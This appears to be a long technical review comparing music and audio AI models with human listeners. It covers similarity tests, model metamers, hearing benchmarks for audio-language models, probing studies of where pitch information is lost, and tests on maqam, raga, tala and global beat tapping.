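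ŷ = Σ w_k · [cos(X_k, A_k) − cos(X_k, B_k)]

Here X_k, A_k and B_k are the embeddings of part k in the three excerpts, and cos is cosine similarity. The full mix counts as one more part. A positive ŷ means A is closer to X. Vohra and Akama fitted the weights w_k to listeners' choices, using the same weights for all triplets.

For MuQ-MuLan, this raised agreement from 86.8% to 90.4% on triplets not used in the fitting. The 86.8% lies between the network's scores of 72.4% and 96.6%, so the test apparently pooled both kinds of triplet. Each test used 30% of about 330 triplets, so the gain of 3.6 percentage points amounts to only three or four triplets. Separation did not improve agreement for CLAP.

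The fitted weights are not a reliable account of which instruments matter to listeners. Drums received 0.83, guitar 0.61, vocals 0.33, bass 0.32 and piano 0.27, but none of the songs contain singing and the separated vocal track was nearly silent. The vocal weight must reflect traces of other instruments, artefacts of the separation or chance. Perfectly separated instruments, which the collection also provides, gave only 87.4%, so the improvement may not come from hearing each instrument clearly. The largest weight, 1.64, went to the full mix, which the method does not explain. Vohra and Akama themselves suspect that the weights partly fit the style of this synthesised collection. Users could still adjust the weights to search for songs with similar drums.

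Some tests of music similarity involve no listeners. For example, *Exploring Post-Hoc Disentanglement of Audio Foundation Models for Music Similarity* (2026) counts two tracks as similar if they share a tag. A good score on such a test shows that the model's results match the tags, but the people who wrote the tags may not have compared the tracks.

### How far listeners agree with each other

No model can match listeners perfectly when they disagree with each other. *Discovering the perceptual space of natural sounds from similarity judgments* (Hicks, Medina and McDermott, 2024) measured this limit for sound textures, which are steady natural sounds and not music. Participants heard three sounds and chose the odd one out. When 20 people judged the same three sounds, their choices were consistent 68.5% of the time on average, so no model could be expected to score higher. Distances in the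 networks tested predicted 43% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Fitting a linear transformation of the activations to other judgements raised this to 51%. Some of the mismatch therefore came from giving every number in an activation equal weight, but the score was still well below 68.5%.

Tian and colleagues report no such limit for timbre, so it is hard to say whether 72% is a good score. The limit could be estimated from their data, because Greek and English listeners rated the same 24 sounds in one study. The triplet agreement between the two groups would show how well people do on the same measure.

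Vohra and Akama discarded triplets on which too few listeners agreed, leaving about 330 of the 480 triplets of full mixes. Their scores therefore describe the clearer cases, and listeners may have agreed on some of those by chance. The full-mix triplets averaged between five and six listeners each. If six people guessed, at least five would give the same answer 22% of the time.

More listeners would reduce this noise, but the range of sounds would still be narrow. Most of the timbre studies used Western instruments and held pitch constant within a set, so their ratings can't be used to test whether a model identifies a clarinet's low and high notes as the same instrument. They also provide little evidence about how timbre and pitch interact, which matters because the choice of instrument strongly affected the pitch spiral in Jukebox. Inst-Sim-ABX contains only synthesised music without voices.

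### Different sounds with the same activation

Ratings cover only the sounds that researchers chose to play. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead searched for sounds that a network fails to distinguish, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural sound, then adjusted random noise step by step until the distance between its activations at that layer and the original's was close to zero. The layers above also respond to the resulting sound, called a model metamer, in nearly the same way as to the original.

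If the network discards only differences that don't affect how people recognise a sound, people should recognise the metamer too. Feather and colleagues tested this with two auditory networks trained to recognise spoken words. Twenty participants heard the metamers and chose the word from a list of 793. They recognised metamers from the early layers but far fewer of those from the late layers, many of which sounded like noise, although the networks still identified the words.

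The metamer test is stricter than a similarity test because it can expose errors that natural sounds would not reveal. A network could rank the similarity of every pair of instruments as listeners do and still produce the same activations for a burst of noise as for a violin. But passing the test proves little. Even a network that copied its input unchanged would pass, since its only metamers would be copies of the original.

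Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late metamers, so much of the mismatch appears to be specific to each network rather than required by the task. Training the networks on examples altered to mislead them made the metamers more recognisable, though still less so than natural speech. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports the network-specific explanation by showing that, in image networks, metamers matched to several networks at once can be recognisable even when they come from late layers.

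No one appears to have published this test for a trained music model. The nearest work, *Musical Metamerism with Time–Frequency Scattering* (Lostanlen and Han, 2024), describes how to turn any recording into a different one with nearly the same values on a fixed set of measurements. These measurements capture how energy changes over time and across frequencies but ignore small shifts in either. The method uses no trained network, and Lostanlen and Han did not test the results on listeners.

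An encoder such as MuQ would suit a search for metamers (different sounds that produce nearly the same activations), because the search has to trace how small changes in the sound affect the activations. This is harder in MusicGen, where the transformer receives discrete tokens. Researchers would also have to choose what listeners should recognise. A metamer made from the MuQ layer where key is easiest to decode might preserve the key but lose the melody, so listeners could judge the key correctly and still fail to name the tune.

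### The order of layers and the order of hearing

Another comparison concerns the order in which networks and people process sound. Gautam (2026) tested four audio networks on six tasks in a master's thesis, *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks*. In the three convolutional networks, which build patterns from small neighbouring regions of the input, note names were easiest to identify from early layers and genre from deeper ones. This order was less distinct in the fourth network, a transformer. The thesis also reports that a genre classifier's representations of instruments causally affect its classifications. For example, adding a "guitar" direction made it more likely to classify a recording as rock or metal.

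The order of the layers is well supported for these networks, but the claim that it resembles human hearing is based on an analogy with theories of perception rather than a comparison with listeners' responses. Kanatas and colleagues found that the order does not hold in music models trained to predict what comes next.

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. *Brains on Beats* (2016) compared networks trained to tag music with activity in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes sound. Shallow layers corresponded more to the front of this region and deep layers to the back. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) compared many networks with brain scans of 28 people who heard 165 natural sounds. In most networks, middle layers best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and deep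 layers best predicted activity in the areas around it. The two networks trained to recognise musical genres predicted brain responses less well than those trained on words, speakers or everyday sounds.

These predictions come from a formula fitted separately to each small part of the brain. A network can therefore score well if the relevant information is somewhere in a layer, even if that layer ignores differences that people hear. Feather and colleagues tested 17 auditory networks and found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how well a network predicted responses across the auditory cortex and how recognisable its metamers were.

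## Hearing tests for models that answer in words

Audio-language models answer questions about recordings, so they can take much the same hearing tests as people. The tasks in three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 come from psychology experiments and from ear training, exercises that teach music students to identify notes, intervals and chords.

The most informative task is recognising a tune in a new key. In C major, "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins C C G G A A G. In E flat major, it begins E flat, E flat, B flat, B flat, C, C, B flat. Every note has changed, but the steps between them, in semitones, are the same: 0, up 7, 0, up 2, 0, down 2. Most people recognise the tune from these steps, an ability known as relative pitch. Naming a single note without a reference takes absolute pitch, which few people have. A system with only absolute pitch would have to name the notes, calculate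 the steps between them and compare the results.

### The same music as sound and as notes

Carone, Ripollés and Roman (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. They presented every item both as a recording and as MIDI, a format that lists each note as a number (middle C is 60) with its timing. If a model answers correctly from the MIDI but not from the recording, it can interpret the question and work out the answer from the notes, so it must be failing to get usable information from the sound.

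One task used 20 pairs of melodies played on guitar or piano. Half the pairs were the same tune in two keys, and the other half were two different tunes. Another task used 44 piano chords, which the models had to classify as major, minor, diminished or dominant (a major chord with an extra note ten semitones above the root).

The third task concerned syncopation, the placing of accents off the beat. In a typical question, a drummer plays for eight seconds while the hi-hat cymbal marks steady half-beats. A person taps along, counts the bass drum and snare hits that fall between taps, and chooses 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. With MIDI, the count requires only arithmetic. At 120 beats per minute, for example, a hit at 0.75 seconds falls between two beats.

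The researchers asked for the answer alone, for step-by-step reasoning, or for a transcription that a small program then evaluated. They tried each method with and without worked examples. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (%) across these six variants.

| Task | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MIDI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MIDI | Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | Qwen2.5-Omni, MIDI |
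|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syncopation | 20 | 20–65 | 80–100 | 20–40 | 84–100 | 20–40 | 20–35 |
| Tune in a new key | 50 | 80–95 | 100 | 56–95 | 95–100 | 35–90 | 10–90 |
| Chord quality | 25 | 14–52 | 98–100 | 7–32 | 50–100 | 7–34 | 23–100 |

The Gemini models were close to perfect with MIDI in most variants, but with audio even the better one reached only 65% on syncopation and 52% on chords. The comparison is less informative about Qwen2.5-Omni, which often failed with MIDI too. It scored 100% on MIDI chords only when it could copy out the numbers and let the program classify them. The below-chance chord scores for audio also come from the transcription method, because a single wrong note usually produces a chord that fits none of the four patterns.

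Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at recognising tunes in a new key, but this doesn't establish that it has relative pitch. Different tunes usually also differ in rhythm, and some of the instructions included the hint that a drastically different rhythm probably meant a different tune. A model could therefore have compared the rhythms and ignored the intervals between notes.

A published example of Gemini's transcriptions supports this suspicion. The real tune began G, C, G, F, G, B flat in one recording and four semitones higher in the other. Gemini wrote G, E flat, G, B flat, E flat, G for the first recording, which falls where the tune rises, and the same wrong figure four semitones higher for the second. From these notes alone, the program would still correctly classify the tunes as matching. The notes are those of the tonic chords of E flat major and G major, so Gemini may have identified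 the keys and made up the melody. Pairs of tunes with identical rhythms and only one different step would be a much better test.

### Ten tasks and 200 listeners

The same researchers compared models with people in a larger test, *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025), which has ten tasks with 20 trials each. They added NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 to the three models above. Each of the 200 online listeners did half of the benchmark. Only six listeners counted as expert musicians, so the scores for that group are rough.

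In one task, a person hears an excerpt and decides whether it changes key. A listener does this by keeping a sense of the tonic and noticing when another note begins to sound like home. Both the listeners and the models first received instructions and an example of each possible answer, except that Audio Flamingo 3 received no examples because it followed instructions unreliably when given examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the models' scores averaged over three runs.

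| Task | Chance | All listeners | Six musicians | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, step by step | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 25 | 90 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| Shape of a melody | 25 | 70 | 95 | 97 | 97 | 23 | 25 |
| Note outside the key | 50 | 74 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 50 |
| Matching rhythms | 50 | 93 | 100 | 97 | 88 | 57 | 50 |
| Tune in a new key | 50 | 93 | 100 | 81 | 98 | 52 | 50 |
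| Major or minor chord | 50 | 67 | 83 | 58 | 57 | 52 | 65 |
| Matching chord sequences | 50 | 61 | 85 | 67 | 47 | 60 | 50 |
| Change of key | 50 | 65 | 92 | 88 | 82 | 62 | 60 |
| More syncopated rhythm | 50 | 60 | 92 | 69 | 62 | 50 | 50 |
| Beats in groups of 3, 4 or 5 | 33 | 44 | 73 | 47 | 50 | 33 | 40 |

Carone and colleagues emphasise the gap between models and expert musicians, which is wide for chords, syncopation and metre. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering directly, scored higher than the average listener on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were major and minor chords and tunes in a new key. Many ordinary listeners cannot do the more theoretical tasks either, so a low score there doesn't by itself show that a model differs from most people. Qwen2.5-Omni's failure to identify whether a melody rises or falls is better evidence of a difference, since untrained listeners did this fairly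 well.

Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for tunes in a new key by 17 points and lowered its score for chord sequences by 20. The written reasoning was also a poor guide to how the model reached its answers. In 37 correct answers about syncopation, the reasoning always supported the right rhythm but gave the exact number of off-beat hits in only four.

The researchers also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt for four of the tasks. More examples improved the Gemini models' accuracy only on the task about the shape of a melody, whereas listeners with more musical training did better on all four. The comparison is loose because a few worked examples are very different from years of lessons.

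### Naming notes and judging intervals

A model may fail at chords or melodies because it cannot identify the individual notes. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 tasks, ranging from naming a single tone to following one voice in a Bach chorale. The sounds came from four electronic waveforms and 15 synthesised instruments, including a voice. The study compared five models with two dedicated pitch trackers. One tracker uses fixed signal-processing calculations, and the other, Basic Pitch, is a small neural network.

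The researchers asked the models to name notes by letter and octave, MIDI number and frequency, and counted the best answer, which favours the models. Even so, the best model averaged 53.9%, compared with 73.2% and 75.2% for the trackers. In the table of selected scores, those for writing down sequences and following a voice include partial credit, and the others are the percentage of correct answers.

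| Task | Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Signal processing | Basic Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a single note | 91.6 | 14.9 | 95.8 | 98.7 |
| Name a note after a named reference | 96.2 | 58.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Write down a sequence of notes | 86.5 | 18.2 | 94.6 | 99.6 |
| Say which of two notes is higher | 72.7 | 71.2 | 98.5 | 81.8 |
| Give the interval between two successive notes | 15.7 | 19.5 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
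| Identify chord quality | 13.0 | 13.0 | 58.9 | 77.6 |
| Follow one voice in a Bach chorale | 46.4 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.3 |
| Average of all 28 tasks | 53.9 | 19.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 |

In the reference task, a person might hear a tone, learn that it is an A, and then have to name a second tone. A trained musician without absolute pitch recognises the interval, say a major third upwards, and counts from A to C sharp. Unlike such a musician, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus can name single notes without a reference, almost as well as the trackers do, but it rarely gives the interval between two notes, although naming both and subtracting would be enough.

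*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with simpler questions. Three people always picked the higher of two sounds, but were right 87% of the time when they had to call a single sound high or low. Qwen3-Omni, an older model, scored 83% on the comparison and 90% on the single sounds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more like a musician with relative pitch. On the same 130 target notes, a reference raised its accuracy from 13.8% to 58.5%. But it was nearly as bad as Qwen at identifying intervals, and guessing notes near the reference would also raise accuracy somewhat.

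The form of the answer also affects the score. In 16 tasks that asked for notes, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus scored 74.0% with letter names, 45.0% with MIDI numbers and 33.8% with frequencies on the same recordings. The model must therefore have had information about many of the notes it got wrong when answering in numbers.

Multiple choice with five options raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy even more, from 7.1% to an average of 58.7%, but guessing could account for much of the gain. The researchers again counted an answer as correct if any of the three notations was right, and three independent guesses would succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time.

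A high score can also depend on how long the test notes last. Audio Flamingo Next, the successor to Audio Flamingo 3, correctly named 59.5% of four-second notes, but only 19.0% of one-second notes and 26.2% of one-minute notes. Its training data included a collection of isolated four-second notes. Earlier benchmarks had used the same collection, so they probably overstated how well such models identify pitch.

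### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do better, but most still answer fewer questions correctly from a recording than from a list of its notes. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 multiple-choice questions taken from piano teachers' videos. They cover details such as notes and chords, as well as accompaniment and style. The researchers asked each question in three ways: with a list of the passage's notes, with a recording of it, and with no music. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 25%.

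| Model | No music | List of notes | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8 | 93.2 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 89.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 88.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0 | 57.2 | 63.2 |
| Inkling (open) | 47.2 | 66.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni (open) | 44.8 | 47.2 | 49.2 |

The first column shows how much the models could infer from the wording of the questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notes added 25.6 points and the recording added 16.8, about two-thirds as much. For the open models, sound added at most six points, even when the researchers replaced the original recordings with clean synthesised versions. GPT-6 Astra missed only 17 questions when given the notes, and five of those involved errors in the benchmark.

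Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus is an exception because it did better with the recordings than with the notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the recordings even though it is poor at naming notes, so most of these questions evidently don't require absolute pitch, and a piano teacher without it could answer them too.

The gap is wider when questions concern individual notes in several voices. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) generated questions from choral music, such as which interval comes second in the bass. On one collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75% correctly from notation in text form and 31% from audio, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the difference is unfair to the model, because the questions used voice labels that may be impossible to match to a mixed recording. *MuSP-Bench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and Miao, 2026), which used questions written by people, also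 found that leading models had more trouble with audio than with scores. None of these tests includes Gemini 4, Google's newest model.

### Where the information is lost

When a model fails only with audio, its encoder may not have captured the relevant information. The information may also be lost in the projector or the language model, or it may reach the end without affecting the answer. Comparing audio with MIDI cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers can decode pitch and chords from music generators, but many audio-language models use encoders trained mainly on speech.

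Sun and colleagues trained probes for pitch, loudness and ten other properties of sound on the encoders of eight systems. The probes averaged at least 60% accuracy for every encoder, while most of the complete systems scored around 50%, which is chance. In those systems, the encoders evidently capture more than the answers show. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, whose answers were about as accurate as the probes or better. Each probe had only 50 training examples, so the encoders may contain more information than the probes detected.

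Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, looked inside the language model itself. They joined two pieces of speech and asked the model which was higher in pitch. A probe on an early layer of Gemma-4 12B was right 97.9% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 49.4% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the figures were 88.0% and 54.3%. The probe's task was easier because the researchers supplied the starting point of each piece and the difference between the two average activations. The model had to find the pieces and compare them itself.

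They then retrained the layers in which such information became harder to decode. On questions about patterns within a recording, including pitch comparisons, Gemma's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 66.2% and Qwen's from 34.0% to 78.4%. Across the properties they probed, the accuracy of the models' answers improved much more than that of the probes at the last layer. This suggests that the models mainly learned to use information they already had.

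The closest evidence for music is about instruments rather than pitch. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) built small audio-language models by connecting different encoders to the same language model. With one encoder, a probe identified an instrument's family 90% of the time, but the complete model chose the right option 8% of the time, below the 11% expected from guessing. Much of the information could still be decoded from the language model's last layer.

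Jo and colleagues next retrained only the weights that produce the answer letters, which raised accuracy by 30 to 42 points on average across six tasks. This is much like training another linear probe on the last layer, but it does show that the information had reached the position from which the model answers. However, these models had been trained to transcribe speech, recognise emotions and describe sounds, which hardly required them to connect instrument families with letters. Commercial systems with more varied training may fail for other reasons.

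Other speech studies find that some information does fade as it passes through the model. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports that pitch and loudness become much harder to decode inside the language model. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that one system lost information about speaking style where the audio part meets the language model, while another kept the information but did not use it.

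Models sometimes fail because they have to search for the relevant moment. The models Shin tested could judge two-second segments but did no better than chance when asked to locate the described moment in the whole song. Recognising a tune in a new key also requires finding and comparing passages, so a model might detect each melody and still fail to match the intervals between their notes.

None of these studies probed for musical intervals or chords, so it is still unclear why models fail on those tasks. Researchers could find out for an open model with pairs of tunes that have the same rhythm. They would train probes at the encoder, the projector and several layers of the language model to detect whether the two tunes in a pair have the same intervals, then test the probes on pairs of new tunes that the model itself gets wrong.

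## Scales, tunings and beats outside Western theory

The hearing tests for audio-language models covered Western notes, chords and beats, as did nearly every earlier experiment. SynTheory has twelve pitch classes, the study of Aria used Bach chorales, and the rings of twelve features that Lin and Xia found in MuQ depend on shifting recordings by semitones. If a model's concepts match Western theory, the model may have learned how music works, or the match may only reflect its mostly Western training recordings. Testing models on music with notes between the piano keys, or with uneven beats, helps to distinguish these explanations.

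### A maqam, a raga and a tala

A maqam is a melodic system in Arab music, and Turkish music has a related system called makam. Bozkurt (2025) explains in *An Open Research Dataset of the 1932 Cairo Congress of Arab Music* that a maqam includes a scale, typical melodic phrases, an order of importance among the notes and expected ways of moving to another maqam.

*MazzikaAI* (Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale of maqam bayati on D. The scale's second note, E half-flat, lies midway between E flat and E. The table gives the textbook distances in cents (hundredths of a semitone).

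| Note | D | E half-flat | F | G | A | B flat | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents above the lower D | 0 | 150 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

These distances come from a theory that divides the octave into 24 equal steps. According to Bozkurt, most scholars treat it as a "conceptual map" for comparing intervals rather than a record of what musicians play. In an Egyptian recording of bayati from 1932, the third note is somewhat lower than 300 cents, and the second is about midway between the first and the third. Tuning also seems to vary by region. In maqam husayni, the second note is close to a quarter tone in the Egyptian recordings but not in those from Iraq or Tunisia. This comparison uses only seven recordings, however.

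Chroma has only twelve totals, and none of them is for E half-flat. The note's energy is split between the totals for E flat and E, so a steady half-flat note can look much like a melody that alternates between the two.

A raga is the melodic framework of a piece in Indian classical music. Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026) say in *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* that a raga specifies the permitted notes and the mood, while characteristic ornaments shape the movement between notes. With C as the tonic, for example, raga Bhupali uses C, D, E, G and A, with most emphasis on E. Raga Deshkar uses the same five notes but emphasizes A most. So a list of notes is not enough to identify a raga, even when a piano can play all of them.

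A tala is a repeating cycle of beats. *Revisiting Meter Tracking in Carnatic Music using Deep Learning Approaches* (Prabhu, 2025) describes the talas of Carnatic music, the classical tradition of southern India. Adi tala has eight beats, which musicians mark with hand gestures in sections of four, two and two. Each beat contains four faster pulses, and a player may group the cycle's 32 pulses as 7, 7, 4, 6 and 8 without leaving the cycle. In some other talas, people may tap along with the section markers, which can be unevenly spaced. Misra chapu, for example, has a cycle of seven that musicians usually feel as three plus four.

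### Tagging recordings from several traditions

*Universal Music Representations?* (Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos, 2025) tested five large models on six collections of recordings. The models were two sizes of MERT, two versions of CLAP and the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio. The task was to predict each recording's tags, such as genre and instruments.

The researchers first trained probes with 512 intermediate units on each model's activations, then retrained the last layer or two of the models as well. They compared the results with published ones for VGG-ish, an older type of network with 3.6 million parameters that had been trained directly on each collection's tags. The smaller MERT model has 95 million parameters.

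Each score in the table is the percentage chance that a recording with a given tag receives a higher value for that tag than a recording without it. Guessing would give 50.

| Collection | VGG-ish | Smaller MERT, probe | Qwen2-Audio, probe | Qwen2-Audio, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western (MagnaTagATune) | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Western (FMA-medium) | 88.9 | 91.7 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Greek folk | 81.0 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
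| Turkish makam | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Hindustani (northern India) | 84.8 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Carnatic | 73.9 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.4 |

Papaioannou and colleagues conclude that the models remain biased towards Western music, because scores tend to fall for traditions further from their training data. But VGG-ish, which learned from each collection's own tags, loses 17 points between MagnaTagATune and the Carnatic recordings, compared with about nine for the other two models, so some of the decline must come from the recordings or the tags. The large models' earlier training helped most on Carnatic music, where they beat VGG-ish by seven or eight points, and helped little with Turkish makam.

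A third test gave the models only three examples of each tag. The method averages the activations of the examples that share a tag or combination of tags, and gives a new recording the tags of the closest average. This test included rarer tags, so the makam recordings had 60 tags instead of 30. On a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tags, VGG-ish scored 56.2 out of 100 on makam. The large models scored between 32 and 47 without further training.

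VGG-ish scored far above the large models, but it had already learned the 30 common makam tags. After the large models had trained on those tags too, the best of them scored 54.0, two points below VGG-ish. This suggests that a very small network with some training on makam recordings can match a large one trained mostly on other music. On the FMA collection, however, retraining put Qwen2-Audio almost 12 points ahead of VGG-ish.

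None of these scores shows that a model represents the modes themselves, because a tag may name an instrument instead. Papaioannou and colleagues leave the separate recognition of makams and ragas to future work.

### Bending towards the half-flat note

Du and colleagues tested whether a generator can produce a quarter tone on request. Their system takes a person's keyboard playing as input and keeps rewriting a text description for Lyria RealTime, a Google model that generates music continuously. For maqam bayati, the description includes the notes, a statement that the half-flat second note is the soul of the maqam, suggestions for slides and ornaments, and a warning against Western major and minor.

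They replayed one recorded performance through the system six times. Three runs used this description, and three used a phrase of similar length about a Western scale instead. Each set of three produced about 18 minutes of melody.

| Measurement | With the maqam description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Melody more than 35 cents from any piano note | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Melody 125–175 cents above D, when near the second note | 59.4% | 24.1% |
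| Number of moments near the second note | 650 | 1,530 |

The description clearly changed the melody, but Lyria spent almost the same amount of time at the half-flat pitch with it as without it. The half-flat band contained about 386 moments with the description (59.4% of 650) and about 369 without it (24.1% of 1,530). The description seems to have worked mainly by keeping the melody away from E flat and E.

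Du and colleagues also measured the energy at every pitch, including the accompaniment, and found no peak at 150 cents. In both sets, the energy around the second note was spread almost evenly over E flat, E half-flat and E. They conclude that the generator bends notes towards the quarter tone but does not tune them to it. Slides could produce this pattern, since a melody that glides from D to F passes through the half-flat band without stopping.

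The result also varied between runs, and one of the three with the description failed to establish D as the main note. The replayed performance was originally a blues session, which may have pulled the accompaniment away from bayati. Because the researchers could not inspect Lyria's activations, they cannot say whether it lacks a representation of the half-flat note or has one that a text description doesn't easily activate.

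### Questions about ragas

Kader and colleagues tested what language models know about South Asian music, not whether they can produce it. They gave 33 models 504 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models were released between 2022 and 2025 and received only text.

| Topic | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatMusician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as ragas and talas | 163 | 90.8% | 12.3% |
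| Composers, instruments and styles | 143 | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Choosing how a written song continues | 198 | 85.2% | 1.9% |

Most open models scored between 23% and 40% on theory, not far from the 25% expected from guessing. ChatMusician, in which Yu and Xia had found connections that matter for predicting a tonic chord, did much worse than guessing, often repeating the question or writing meaningless Bengali. The theory and knowledge questions were in Bengali, so a low score may reflect poor Bengali as much as ignorance of ragas. Asking the same questions in English would separate the two.

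The continuation task was also easier than it sounds, because the wrong options came from other songs and often differed in rhythm or genre. One model scored 69.3% on it but only 36.2% on theory.

Writing new music was harder. The researchers asked nine models to compose songs in the style of Rabindranath Tagore or Kazi Nazrul Islam, two Bengali composers. Three trained annotators recognised 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20 songs as South Asian classical music, but only 40% (eight songs) as the requested style. Some models kept almost perfectly to the requested scale but produced no songs in the right style. A scale doesn't fully define a style, just as it doesn't distinguish the ragas Bhupali and Deshkar, which use the same notes.

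The models wrote in ABC, a text notation that cannot express continuous glides or small changes of pitch, so the 40% figure partly reflects the limits of the notation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer a current model.

### Rhythms that people drift towards

Pitch systems differ between cultures, and so do the rhythms that people find natural. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) measured these rhythmic differences in 39 groups from 15 countries. Their method resembles the game of telephone. A participant hears a random pattern of three clicks that repeats every two seconds, and taps along. The computer then plays the participant's taps back as the next pattern, and the process continues for five rounds.

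For example, a first pattern with gaps of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.95 seconds may end up near 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00, a ratio of 1:1:2, if the person's taps are slightly more regular each time. Repeating this with many random patterns shows which rhythms the participants' taps drift toward, without anyone having to name a rhythm.

In every group, taps clustered around small whole-number ratios. A third of the possible rhythms accounted for at least 61% of the final patterns. But the strength of each ratio differed between groups, often in line with local music. An earlier experiment had found such ratios even among the Tsimane', who showed no octave equivalence when singing. Their preferred ratios differed from those of US participants.

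A music model could therefore share the general human preference for simple ratios but weight them as a Western listener does. Researchers could run nearly the same test on Aria by giving it a few repetitions of a random three-note rhythm, letting it continue, and using its continuation as the next input. Comparing the results with those of all 39 groups would show whose preferences it had learned.

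### Tapping along with 746 people

Beat trackers are networks that mark the beats in a recording. Testing them can show whether a concept of the beat learned from mostly Western examples matches where non-Western listeners hear it. These tests can't show that the concept arises without labels, because beat trackers, unlike MusicGen or MuQ, learn from beats that people have marked.

*GlobalTap* (Botticelli-Wells, Anglada-Tort and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. It recruited 746 people in ten countries: Australia, Brazil, Egypt, France, Japan, Mexico, Poland, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. Half of them had at most one year of musical training. The test used 200 half-minute excerpts of songs from the YouTube charts of 59 countries, excluding songs that had charted in more than one country. The excerpts are therefore popular music, not a sample of traditional repertoires.

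Between 114 and 120 people tapped to each excerpt. They chose which pulse to follow, but the researchers told them to keep their taps "simple, steady and evenly spaced". The researchers pooled the taps, found the moments where many people tapped together and fitted a nearly even series of beats. To check the method, they applied it to 200 other excerpts that already had reference beats. Separate listeners heard clicks marking both sets of beats and rated how well the clicks matched the music, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 4.67 for the new beats and 4.68 for the references.

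They then compared the tappers with two beat trackers. Madmom is an older system with a statistical step that favours regular beats, and Beat This! is a newer transformer without that step. The F-measure treats two beats as matching if they are within 70 milliseconds of each other, and is 1 for perfect agreement. If one series has twice as many beats as the other but is otherwise correct, the F-measure is 0.67.

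| Comparison | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups of 50 tappers | 0.918 |
| Madmom and all tappers | 0.897 |
| Madmom and Beat This! | 0.875 |
| Beat This! and all tappers | 0.841 |

Madmom's beats matched the tappers' almost as well as two groups of tappers matched each other. Madmom and Beat This! differed mainly in which pulse they followed. On a stricter measure that requires the same pulse as the tappers, madmom scored 0.807 and Beat This! scored 0.636. When Botticelli-Wells and colleagues also accepted pulses at half or double the speed, or between the beats, the scores rose to 0.956 and 0.935.

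This is good evidence of a perceptual match for chart music. It provides little information about uneven beats, because both the instructions and the fitting ruled them out. The even series may also have helped madmom, which favours regular beats. The overall scores do not show whether the trackers did worse on songs from particular countries.

People in different countries chose different pulses. In Japan, 7.5% of tapping series went at double the speed typical of the other countries, and 20.1% went at half. In Egypt, 28.1% went at double speed. A tracker that always outputs one pulse cannot match both groups equally well. However, agreement was not reliably higher among people tapping to songs from their own country, and the researchers did not measure how familiar the songs were. Most participants came from an online platform that draws mainly on Western users, so the study probably understates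 how much listeners differ.

### Carnatic metre before and after training

A poor result on non-Western music has at least three possible explanations. The model may have been trained on too few examples, its input or labels may be unable to represent the music, or the test may measure the wrong thing. Prabhu's study tests the first explanation most clearly.

He used 176 Carnatic recordings in four talas, with each beat and the first beat of each cycle marked. He trained on one half of the recordings and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. He tested Beat This! and a much smaller convolutional network, and compared them with an earlier statistical system. The scores are F-measures out of 100.

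| System | Training | Beats | First beat of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier statistical system | Carnatic | 82.5 | 57.4 |
| Small network | Western | 77.1 | 28.9 |
| Small network | Western, then Carnatic | 80.7 | 52.9 |
| Small network | Carnatic only | 84.6 | 63.9 |
| Beat This! | as released | 71.3 | 27.6 |
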